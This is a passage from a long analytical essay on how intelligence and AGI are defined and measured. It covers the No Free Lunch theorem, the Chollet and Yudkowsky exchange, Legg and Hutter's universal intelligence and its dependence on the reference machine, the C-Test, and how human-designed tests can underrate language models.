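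Nobody believes that the actual world is a random draw from all possible problems. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the sky has been blue for a thousand years, yet someone who considered all sequences of colours equally likely would have to think green as likely as blue tomorrow. They propose giving simple patterns more weight than complicated ones, and prove that some learners then do better than chance. They call the advantage they prove "extremely weak", but even a small advantage shows that the theorem's conclusion fails once the problems are not equally likely.

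Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share much of their structure. At most 1 in 512 random strings of digits can be shortened by even ten bits, whereas real datasets compress heavily. In one experiment, they arranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements as pictures, with one number per pixel, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The data had no spatial layout like a photograph's, but the networks still learned rules that worked on new cases.

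LeCun could object that people collected these datasets because they had already thought of the problems, so the datasets are a poor sample of problems that people cannot imagine. But he too has to assume that the world is regular. On the podcast he said that intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and planning with those predictions, and nobody could do that if the past were no guide to the future.

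Another form of the theorem doesn't involve averages, so pointing out that the world is not a random draw doesn't answer it. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), a paper about learners that try to find patterns in streams of zeros and ones, gives a version in which every learner fails at some task at which another succeeds. But that task may be one that nobody ever meets. Legg's construction guarantees a failure only on a sequence at most about as complicated as the learner, which for a human being could be very complicated. This form of the theorem therefore proves that human intelligence is not universal, but Hassabis never claimed that it was, and the theorem doesn't establish how broad human intelligence is.

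The theorem gives specialists no advantage either. A program that only sorts mushrooms also averages 50% over all possible labellings. It does better on real mushrooms only because its assumptions fit them, and a broader program could share those assumptions. Goldfeder and colleagues restate the point in terms of energy, arguing that if a learner spreads a finite amount over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but a child who learns to add can do infinitely many sums without learning each one separately.

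### An octopus on the Moon

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, had used the theorem for a similar purpose in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Human intelligence, in his view, is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would learn to use its limbs or survive more than a few days. He concluded that improving an agent's brain alone cannot raise its intelligence without limit, because its body and surroundings would have to develop as well.

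Yudkowsky replied in December 2017, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) He accepted the theorem and denied that it matters in a world with as much order as this one. To show how one method can be more general than another, he compared ways of predicting whether a coin will land heads or tails:

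- A fixed rule always gives heads a chance of 73%. No rule does better if that happens to be the coin's true bias, but this one never learns anything.
- Laplace's rule starts at 50% and learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about 67%. It can learn any fixed bias.
- A person can also notice that the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. On that sequence, Laplace's rule settles at about one third for heads and never improves.
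- Solomonoff induction considers every pattern that a program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It would in time learn any pattern that a reasonably short program can produce.

Each method works in a wider variety of situations than the one before, though it may do slightly worse in a few. If the coin has a bias of 73%, the fixed rule does better than Laplace's at first, but the advantage shrinks within a few dozen throws. Yudkowsky ranks the methods by how well they do in the sorts of environment the real world tends to produce. This is not a human standard, so the charge of circularity does not apply.

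He makes the same comparison between people and octopuses. People have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, because the problem that humans solve is general enough to carry over from air to a vacuum. The Moon still has a lot in common with the Earth, such as the charge of an electron, and people would be helpless in a universe where past measurements did not help predict future ones. He allows that the part of the human brain that controls movement may be too specialised to adapt to an octopus's body, but he expects people at a console to learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

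The Moon landing is less clear evidence about individual minds. No one person could have built the rocket, and Chollet holds that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, rather than in brains. Yudkowsky answers that humans built that civilisation without outside teachers, whereas chimpanzees and octopuses built nothing like it. This supports a large difference between species, but it doesn't show how much a better brain would add within an existing civilisation, which a forecaster of an intelligence explosion needs to know.

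### The proposed replacement

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". In their abstract, this is a system that could learn to outdo people at "anything important that we can do" and could also take on tasks that people can't do. Their formal definition is broader, covering "any task humans can do", important or not, as well as useful tasks outside the human range. Success is measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. They expect such intelligence to come from specialised parts rather than one all-purpose model, and they say that different AIs should handle folding proteins and folding laundry.

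The human standard returns in several places. People set the level the machine must exceed and supply most of the list of tasks, and somebody must decide which of the other tasks have utility. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates and leave the choice to others. That choice determines which tasks outside the human range count, and the abstract's wording requires a similar judgment of what is "important" within that range. If utility means usefulness to people, a machine's skill at a task useful only to bats would not count.

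This doesn't make the definition anthropocentric, since people have a good reason to want machines that are useful to them. OpenAI could defend its definition of AGI in the same way. That definition mentions economically valuable work, and Goldfeder and colleagues reject it. They can fairly reply that OpenAI uses the word "general" and they do not.

The objection to the ever-growing set of tasks in OpenAI's definition also applies to speed of learning, because a tester still has to choose what the machine should learn. Suppose one system learns to fill in tax forms in an hour and to predict the shapes of proteins in a year, while another needs a month for each. Which system is faster depends on how much weight the tester gives each task. The tester also has to decide whether to measure speed in hours, examples or energy.

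It is hard to say what would count as evidence against Goldfeder and colleagues' preference for specialists. Goldblum and colleagues describe a trend away from specialisation, in which single architectures have replaced separate systems for images, language and tables. But Goldfeder and colleagues note that some large models send each query to specialised groups of parameters, which they count as specialisation inside the model. By that standard, a machine that outperformed every rival at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry would confirm their view as long as it used different parts for each task. People who buy the machine, or worry about it, will mostly care that it can do both. MIRI similarly argues, in its reply to Chollet, that whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred matters little if it pursues goals coherently as seen from outside.

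### What each side still has to show

LeCun and his co-authors need evidence that problems people cannot learn to solve are common in the real world. Such evidence is hard to get because people choose most of the problems they are tested on. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, for instance, kept only games that at least two testers finished. What people can imagine also changes. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody in 1517 would have recognised a design for an air conditioner as a way of cooling a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People have since learned the principle with the same kind of brain. Some problems may always be beyond them, but a list of things that humans currently do badly doesn't establish this.

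Hassabis needs evidence that people can learn a very wide range of things with the time and data they have. Chess and airliners are better evidence for that than Turing-completeness, although they don't show where the range ends.

Chollet and Yudkowsky agree that any learner needs some experience before it can manage a new body or a new task. They disagree about whether a very capable machine would need three days of it or three decades. Chollet's argument requires an estimate of that amount, which the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't provide.

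Yudkowsky's argument depends on someone being able to build a machine with well above human generality. Solomonoff induction doesn't meet this requirement, because no computer can run it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents an argument, originally from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Humans are far less general than Solomonoff induction, but that doesn't show how much closer to it engineers could get. For practical evidence, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed the best human players. He sees no sharp difference between what it did and learning to do science. One difference is that a program can play millions of games of Go against itself and know at once who won each one, whereas a chemist has to wait for an experiment and a doctor may wait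 years for a trial result.

A forecaster of the singularity could accept everything Goldfeder and colleagues say about how narrow human intelligence is. They aim for a machine that learns to outdo people at any task people can do. Those tasks include designing AI systems, which is the only one Good's argument depends on.

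## Definitions of intelligence that leave humans out

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it can't be used to compare a fly with a chess program. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a scale that would fit both. They condensed definitions from psychologists and other experts into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula, which they describe as "in no way anthropocentric".

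### A score for any agent

In their framework, an agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and whoever pays out are the environment. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time, and one who guesses at random wins a third of the time.

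The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of its success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

- *π* is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- *μ* is an environment. It determines what the agent observes and what earns a reward, so it includes a goal.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. If the coin game paid half a point in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on, the player who always guessed one head would expect 0.5.
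- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.

A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because no program much shorter than the record would print it. The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter define complexity relative to a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that somebody picks beforehand. Like a programming language, the reference machine determines what counts as a program and how long each program is.

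The environments need unequal weights, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection has some force, because the weighting makes most of the test simple and so rewards agents that expect a simple world.

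The formula ranks some agents differently than a human observer might. Deep Blue scores very low because it only plays chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

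No computer can run AIXI or calculate an exact universal intelligence score, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this limit on computation makes a practical test hard to build.

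Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, arguing that nothing with finite resources could do well across all computable environments. That would count against universal intelligence as an engineering target, but a measure only has to give every agent a score, even if no agent does well. A more practical problem is that nobody knows the human score. Legg and Hutter suspect that it may not be high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

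### When the reference machine changes

Suppose one environment, Echo, rewards an agent for repeating the symbol it just received, and another, Contrary, rewards it for sending the opposite symbol. An agent called Copycat always repeats, so it earns the full reward of 1 in Echo and nothing in Contrary. An agent called Rebel always sends the opposite, so its results are reversed. The two agents do equally well in every other environment. On the first reference machine, copying is a built-in operation, so Echo takes 2 bits to specify and Contrary takes 5. On the second machine, swapping symbols is built in, so Echo takes 5 bits and Contrary takes 2.

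| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Echo | 2^(−2) = 1/4 | 2^(−5) = 1/32 |
| Weight of Contrary | 2^(−5) = 1/32 | 2^(−2) = 1/4 |
| Copycat's points from the two | 0.25 | about 0.03 |
| Rebel's points from the two | about 0.03 | 0.25 |

Copycat is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and Rebel on the second, although neither has changed its behaviour.

The invariance theorem seems to rule this out. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it is first given a translating program. A program written for the first machine therefore works on the second with the translator in front of it, so switching machines can raise the complexity of a string by at most the length of the translator. The same holds in the other direction. The limit is a constant because the same translator works for every string.

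The example doesn't violate the theorem, because both complexities change by only 3 bits. But the formula puts complexity in an exponent, so adding 3 bits divides a weight by 8. If one weight rises eightfold while another falls eightfold, the ratio between them changes by a factor of 64, enough to turn a ratio of 8 to 1 into 1 to 8. In general, if complexities can change by up to *c* bits, the theorem guarantees a ranking only when one agent's score is more than 2^(2*c*) times the other's. With a translator of just 10 bits, one score must be more than a million times the other. Such gaps hardly ever occur, because even an agent that acts at random scores points in environments that reward every action.

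The theorem is useful when complexities are large, because 100 bits more or less make little difference to a string with a complexity of a million bits. It also works well for pure prediction, because Solomonoff induction makes only a limited number of extra mistakes on a computable sequence when the machine is changed. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives the most weight to the simplest environments, and for them 100 bits are an enormous change.

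Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggest allowing only machines with few internal states and symbols, and they expect that switching between such simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Hutter helped prove that the choice of machine can matter a great deal if it is unrestricted.

### An agent that never tests its fears

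Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "always press the left button". They construct a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but never gives any reward again after a single violation. An AIXI agent using this machine will follow the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never learns that breaking the rule would not really end its rewards, because following the rule gives no evidence either way and testing it would mean risking all future reward.

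Suppose the task is to predict zeros and ones, and the rule gets only every third digit right. AIXI will stick to the rule and be right a third of the time, while someone tossing a coin would be right half the time.

From constructions like this, Leike and Hutter derive three results about the intelligence measure:

- An AIXI with a badly chosen machine can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on the ordinary measure.
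- An ordinary AIXI can score almost nothing if the measure itself uses a bad machine. Say that AIXI's first move would be to press left. The measure can give 99% of the weight to an environment in which pressing left first earns nothing for ever and any other first move earns the full reward. AIXI then gets at most 1%, and a device with its right button stuck down gets at least 99%.
- Any behaviour that a computer can produce, including doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score on some machine.

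They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Dominance can't settle the comparison either. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so AIXI doesn't dominate even a stone. For any two agents that ever act differently, some environment leads them to the point where their actions first differ and from then on rewards only the one that was supposed to be worse. For one agent to dominate another, somebody has to exclude some environments and specify which ones.

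The best reply is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. On one of them, the shortest program is longer than the agent's whole lifetime, and no engineer would use such a language. The ranking of agents may be fairly stable across ordinary languages. Legg and Hutter report that the order of their simplest agents, from random guesser to forward planner, did not depend much on which natural machine they assumed. This supports rough comparisons, such as ranking a learner above a random guesser, but it doesn't help to rank two capable agents that are good at different things, which is the case people disagree about.

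The reply also needs a definition of "natural", and nobody has found one. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by calculating how likely each universal machine was to simulate each of the others, but the process doesn't settle on a stable answer. Another proposal is to accept only machines that have a short translator to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Requiring a short translator also does little to exclude bad machines. If the tiny reward in Leike and Hutter's construction is a thousandth of the maximum, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to run programs written for the good one.

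Another reply is to change the agent. An AIXI agent that sometimes explores will discover that the threat is empty, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that extra exploration alleviates the problem. But exploration is risky because some mistakes are permanent, and an agent that tries everything will eventually try something fatal. Changing the agent also does not fix a measure that gives 99% of its weight to one strange environment.

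### Software and whatever runs it

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks that the trouble with AIXI is a symptom of a mistake in the whole idea of superintelligent software. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues along these lines:

1. What a program does depends on what interprets it. The same string of bits might play chess on one machine and do nothing on another.
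2. Success in the world therefore depends on the program *f*₁, the interpreter *f*₂ and the body and surroundings *f*₃ together, which he writes as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)).
3. So a claim about how well *f*₁ performs, taken alone, is subjective.
4. Theories of superintelligent software make claims of this kind.
5. An objective theory has to describe a mind as part of its environment from the start.

Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes' belief that mind and body are separate substances that interact in the pineal gland. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) also finds traces of dualism in research on intelligence, but proposes nearly the opposite solution. It looks for intelligence in the computational mechanism, while Bennett wants to describe only inputs and outputs.

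The second step has some merit. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights would underrate them. A person taking a universal intelligence test would need someone to turn its signals into pictures or sounds, and her score would depend on how well this was done. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra recently got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses.

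The argument goes wrong at its third step. Water's boiling point depends on air pressure, but it isn't subjective, because one can state the pressure. A forecaster can likewise specify a model, the chips it runs on and the tools it can use. Engineers also work hard to make interpreters interchangeable, so the same chess program can choose the same moves on a laptop and a server. The machine in Leike and Hutter's theorem determines which environments AIXI considers likely before AIXI has seen anything, whatever hardware AIXI might run on, so it isn't an interpreter in this sense. Bennett admits that his analogy involves "significant abuse of notation". The theorem proves that an agent can suffer from bad initial assumptions, which could happen as easily to an animal as to a program.

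Bennett proposes choosing between rules by what he calls weakness instead of simplicity. When two rules both give the right answers in every case so far, he chooses the one that forbids less in cases that haven't come up yet, on the principle that explanations should be no more specific than necessary. He defends a proof that no other criterion allows more efficient learning from few examples. He uses this result to derive an upper bound on intelligence that no finite system can reach, and concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have assumed.

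The proof itself relies on two choices. Somebody must specify a vocabulary, the set of basic facts used to express inputs, outputs and rules, and Bennett assumes that all tasks in that vocabulary are equally likely. He thinks any other assumption would attribute a preference among goals to the environment. But equal chances depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If a vocabulary has only "red" and "not red", red is 50% likely, and if it has "red", "green" and "blue", red is 33% likely. Bennett could answer that the vocabulary is a physical fact about a system's circuits, and that in principle one can compare systems by using every possible fact as the vocabulary. This is a fair answer about the vocabulary, but treating all tasks as equally likely is still a choice about how to weight them.

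Bennett's conclusion about safety doesn't follow from the bound either. Every physical ability has a limit, and a limit is reassuring only if it is close to what people can already do. Bennett doesn't estimate how far humans are below the bound.

### A human scope, stated openly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He doesn't aim for universality. By his measure, if two students start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for the same number of hours, the one who then plays better is more intelligent. He doesn't measure skill because designers can raise it by supplying more data. With enough recorded play of any video game, a program could master that game by looking up the most similar past situation, but it would fail at a new one.

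His definition applies only within a stated scope of tasks, and he argues that this scope should be human:

1. Any measure of intelligence needs a scope.
2. Nothing makes one scope better than another except what somebody values.
3. Human intelligence is itself fitted to a limited range of tasks, so it isn't a sample of some universal ability that researchers could copy.
4. At present, tasks relevant to humans are the only ones that researchers can meaningfully assess.
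5. So they should measure a human-like form of intelligence, with humans as the reference.

For the third step he cites experiments with the travelling salesman problem, in which people look for the shortest route that visits every point on a map. When there are few points, people quickly find nearly the best route. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the crudest methods, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks look similar, but only finding the shortest route resembles something an animal needs to do when it travels home.

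Chollet concludes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary". He uses "anthropocentric" for any human standard. In the narrower sense, the word applies only to a standard that nobody can give a good reason for. Chollet gives a good reason for his standard, so it is not anthropocentric in that sense.

Chollet's fourth step supports his claim that a human-centred scope is legitimate better than his claim that it is necessary. Biologists have measured how well ants remember the way back to food without a scent trail, a task that matters to ants and not to people. The biologists had to know something about ants to think of the test, but they could tell whether the ants succeeded. Researchers can therefore use other scopes, even if the human one is the easiest for people to work with. The human scope is also the most useful one for machines meant to do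 human work, which is all Chollet has to show.

Chollet's formal definition includes a function that assigns a value to each task, and he is unusually open that these values express a subjective frame of reference. Anyone interested in human-like intelligence would assign zero to tasks irrelevant to human life. Legg and Hutter's weights also favour some tasks over others, but a reader has to study the reference machine to find out which. Chollet's definition still depends on a reference machine too, since his programs run on a universal Turing machine that he assumes to be fixed.

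To make the comparison fair, Chollet wants tests to assume only the knowledge that humans are born with. He draws on developmental psychology, which holds that infants expect objects to persist and move as wholes, expect some things to act with a purpose, and have a basic sense of small numbers and of space. His original ARC puzzles were meant to require no other knowledge. He notes that other primates largely share this knowledge, so the starting point is less specific to humans than the choice of tasks is.

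*On the Measure of Intelligence* offers its definition as one useful definition among several. That partly answers *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a harder problem, that the benchmark may only measure skill at one class of puzzle. If so, it would not cover even the scope its designer declared.

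Legg and Hutter would leave efficiency out of the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But by efficiency they mean the use of computing resources, while Chollet mainly means the use of experience. Their formula also favours quick learning, because any reward an agent misses while learning lowers its total.

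The main difference is that Legg and Hutter give full credit for success that comes from built-in knowledge, while Chollet discounts it. Someone worried about what a machine might do next year has reason to prefer Legg and Hutter's measure, because a weapon the machine designs from memorised recipes works as well as one it invents. Chollet's measure is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, because each generation of machines would have to design something better than any machine it had learned about.

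### Letter puzzles for any kind of mind

In the late 1990s, before any of these definitions appeared, José Hernández-Orallo, who has long worked on AI evaluation, and his colleagues devised the C-Test to try to measure intelligence without a human scale. Legg and Hutter describe it as a relative of their own measure. The test consists of series like those in IQ tests, but the difficulty of each item comes from a calculation instead of from how many people get it wrong.

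The item a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and its answer is m. The harder item a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves two series, one that goes backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. The designers used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. They kept only items in which one continuation is clearly simpler than any other. People who took the test got plausible results. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that no other formal definition of intelligence had yet produced a usable test.

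Keeping only clear-cut items is a clever way to limit the effect of the choice of reference machine. If the simplest continuation is simpler than the alternatives by a wide margin, it stays the simplest under small changes of machine. But the test then leaves out the items whose answers would depend on the machine, so it gives no guidance about them.

The C-Test has no human pass mark, but it still makes human-centred assumptions. The first item is easy only for someone who knows the alphabet, and the second also requires treating the alphabet as a circle in which z comes just before a. A mathematician who had grown up with another script would see the letters as arbitrary shapes. A designer could use other symbols, but test-takers would still have to perceive them through some sense, and the rat would still prefer to work with smells.

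Legg and Hutter's main objection to the letter-series test is that it is passive. The test-taker only observes a series and continues it, whereas most goals require acting and dealing with the consequences. They also object that a collection of special-purpose programs might do well on IQ tests and be nearly useless at anything else. The same could happen with letter series, because people who are good at such puzzles tend to have other abilities too, but a machine may not.

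Chollet disagrees with universal psychometrics, the broader measurement programme that includes Hernández-Orallo's work, because it rejects all human standards and aims for a single absolute scale. The C-Test's difficulty ratings do not come from people, which is some evidence against Chollet's view that only a human scope is workable. But the test covers a tiny range of tasks, and its designers judged it partly by whether the human results made sense.

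### The choices that remain

The universal definitions do get rid of some human standards. An agent's score no longer depends on how other people performed, on whether it behaves like a person or on which jobs people pay for. Other choices only move:

| Definition | Where the choice of tasks and weights has gone |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | The reference machine |
| Bennett's bound | The vocabulary, and the assumption that tasks are equally likely |
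| Hernández-Orallo's C-Test | The symbols, the measure of complexity and the selection of clear-cut items |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | An explicit human scope, with a value for each task |

Legg and Hutter's formula, as it stands, can be criticised as arbitrary until someone justifies a choice of reference machine, but not as anthropocentric. For example, a reference machine on which Echo is simpler than Contrary favours Copycat, but this doesn't favour humans.

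People are likely to fall back on human judgment when they try to justify a choice of reference machine. The main reason for rejecting a reference machine that ranks a stuck button above AIXI is that the ranking seems absurd to people. Legg and Hutter themselves point out several times that their formula orders simple agents as one would intuitively expect. Relying on intuition is reasonable up to a point, because "intelligence" is a human word and a formula that ignored its meaning would measure something else. But intuition works best for agents that people understand. Two equally natural reference machines might rank a pair of agents far beyond human ability in different orders, and no one would have an intuition about which ranking was right.

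The score also cannot replace the comparison with people that most talk of superintelligence includes, because an agent can outperform humans on average across all computable environments and still do worse than them in the environment where they live. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads or the Earth.

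## Tests made for people and what a machine's failure shows

Since no universal formula gives a usable score for a real machine, researchers mostly give language models tests that psychologists and linguists designed for people. Such tests rely on many assumptions about the test-taker. A teacher who sets a written arithmetic test assumes that her pupils can read the questions, have enough time and want to pass. She therefore has good reason to think that a pupil who gets every answer wrong can't do the sums. A language model may get every answer wrong for a reason that no teacher would think of.

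### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished performance from competence in 1965. In a March 2026 paper in *Computational Linguistics*, Millière and Rathkopf define both terms without mentioning knowledge, so that they fit machines as well as people. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

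A student can do well on an exam without being competent, by copying a neighbour's answers, or do badly despite knowing the material, because she panics. Millière and Rathkopf observe that psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities, while researchers who study language models almost always allow only for the first. These researchers warn that a model may have memorised the answers to a test, but they seldom ask whether a model that failed has the ability and was prevented from showing it. Millière and Rathkopf consider this difference in treatment a sign of anthropocentric bias unless somebody can justify it.

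"Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition" describes two forms of human-centred bias. Auxiliary oversight is concluding that a system lacks an ability because it failed a task, when something else caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is denying that a system is competent because it does the task differently from humans.

### Animals in front of a mirror

Psychologists encountered auxiliary oversight long before language models existed. In 1970 Gordon Gallup let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, then anaesthetised them and dyed spots on their faces where they could not see them directly. When the chimpanzees woke and looked in the mirror, they touched the spots on their own faces. Researchers have since used this mirror test to find out whether animals of many species recognise themselves.

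An animal that ignores the spot fails the test, but as Millière and Rathkopf point out, it may simply not want to remove the spot. Gorillas treat a direct stare as a threat, so they may avoid looking at the face in the mirror. Dogs recognise one another largely by smell. When psychologists gave a version of the test to 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years, hardly any touched the mark. The six-year-olds very probably recognised themselves, but they may have thought they weren't supposed to touch the mark.

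The cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, has done better on the mirror test than many mammals. In 2019 biologists reported that some of these fish scraped their throats after seeing a coloured mark there in a mirror. A mark that looks like a parasite presumably matters more to a cleaner wrasse than to a gorilla. Some psychologists were not ready to credit a fish with recognising itself, and took the result as a reason to doubt the test.

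### What can get in a language model's way

Lack of motivation is what Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary factor, something outside the ability under test that can spoil the result. They describe three kinds in language models.

An auxiliary task demand is anything a test requires besides the ability being tested. A written arithmetic test, for example, also requires reading. A demand that is trivial for people may be hard for a model. Most adults can easily count the items in a short list, but language models have often got it wrong.

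A machine may also fail a test because it can do too little computation before answering. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a limited amount of computation for each one. If it has to answer at once, it is like a pupil doing long division in her head. Writing out intermediate steps first, known as chain of thought, lets it do more computation. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length, and experiments have found that these models solve more hard problems in mathematics and science when they are allowed to write more before answering.

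Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it produces a word. In one question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what that was. After a few repetitions it rated "jars" as the more likely answer, but after more it rated "glow sticks" higher. Someone who stopped the model early would have concluded that it couldn't understand the sentence.

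Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A network first memorised the sums it had seen. It later developed a method that would work for any sum, but for a while its test score was a poor guide to what it had learned, because the memorised answers still spoiled its results on new sums.

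### Verbs in nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "are" belongs to the subject "keys", and another subject and verb, "man" and "holds", come between them. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nested structures as a hallmark of human language.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. At each verb they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the singular or the plural form, so guessing would be right half the time. In short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", the models made few errors and the largest was nearly perfect. When three words such as "near the cabinets" were added after "man", so that the singular noun stood between two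 plural ones, all four models preferred "hold" to the correct "holds" more than half the time. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, "are", although it is further from its noun.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the same group had already compared an older type of network with people. They concluded that the network could handle only one level of nesting, although its errors partly resembled human ones. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they did better than chance on both. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the Transformer, the design used in GPT-2 and nearly all current language models, had a shortcoming in handling nested structure.

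However, the people and the models had not taken the same test. Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the human participants had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen (2023) repeated the experiment with Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, and put several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than people, even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reexamined the human data and found that, despite their training, people seemed to do little better than chance the first few times they met the difficult structures.

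Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. But size alone doesn't explain it either, because GPT-3, which is larger still, did no better than chance in the hardest condition without examples. Chinchilla might also have learned a trick from the examples, such as matching the first verb to the second noun. Millière and Rathkopf report that it succeeded on sentences more deeply nested than any the human participants saw, where such a simple trick should fail. The comparison with people remains rough because the people were tested in Italian and the models in English.

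### A verdict or a probability

Researchers can test a model's sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better English sentence. Or they can feed it each sentence separately and compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that a model's answers about sentences are not equivalent to the probabilities it assigns to those sentences. Millière and Rathkopf rely on a later experiment by Hu and Michael Frank (2024), which covered 13 models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Measuring probabilities gave different results from asking the models explicitly, and often better ones. Hu and Frank concluded that the explicit question adds a demand of its own, which can hide smaller models' abilities.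 Millière and Rathkopf agree, and call the demand genuine because it makes the results worse and auxiliary because tracking grammar is different from judging it. A three-year-old who says "the dogs are barking" may likewise be unable to say what is wrong with "the dogs is barking".

Critics object that people can judge a single sentence, whereas the probability method can only rank two. It needs a pair because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. A short ungrammatical sentence about a cat may well be more probable than a long grammatical one about a theodolite. When critics used probability to sort single sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, they got only 55% to 61% right, even with the best possible cut-off for each model.

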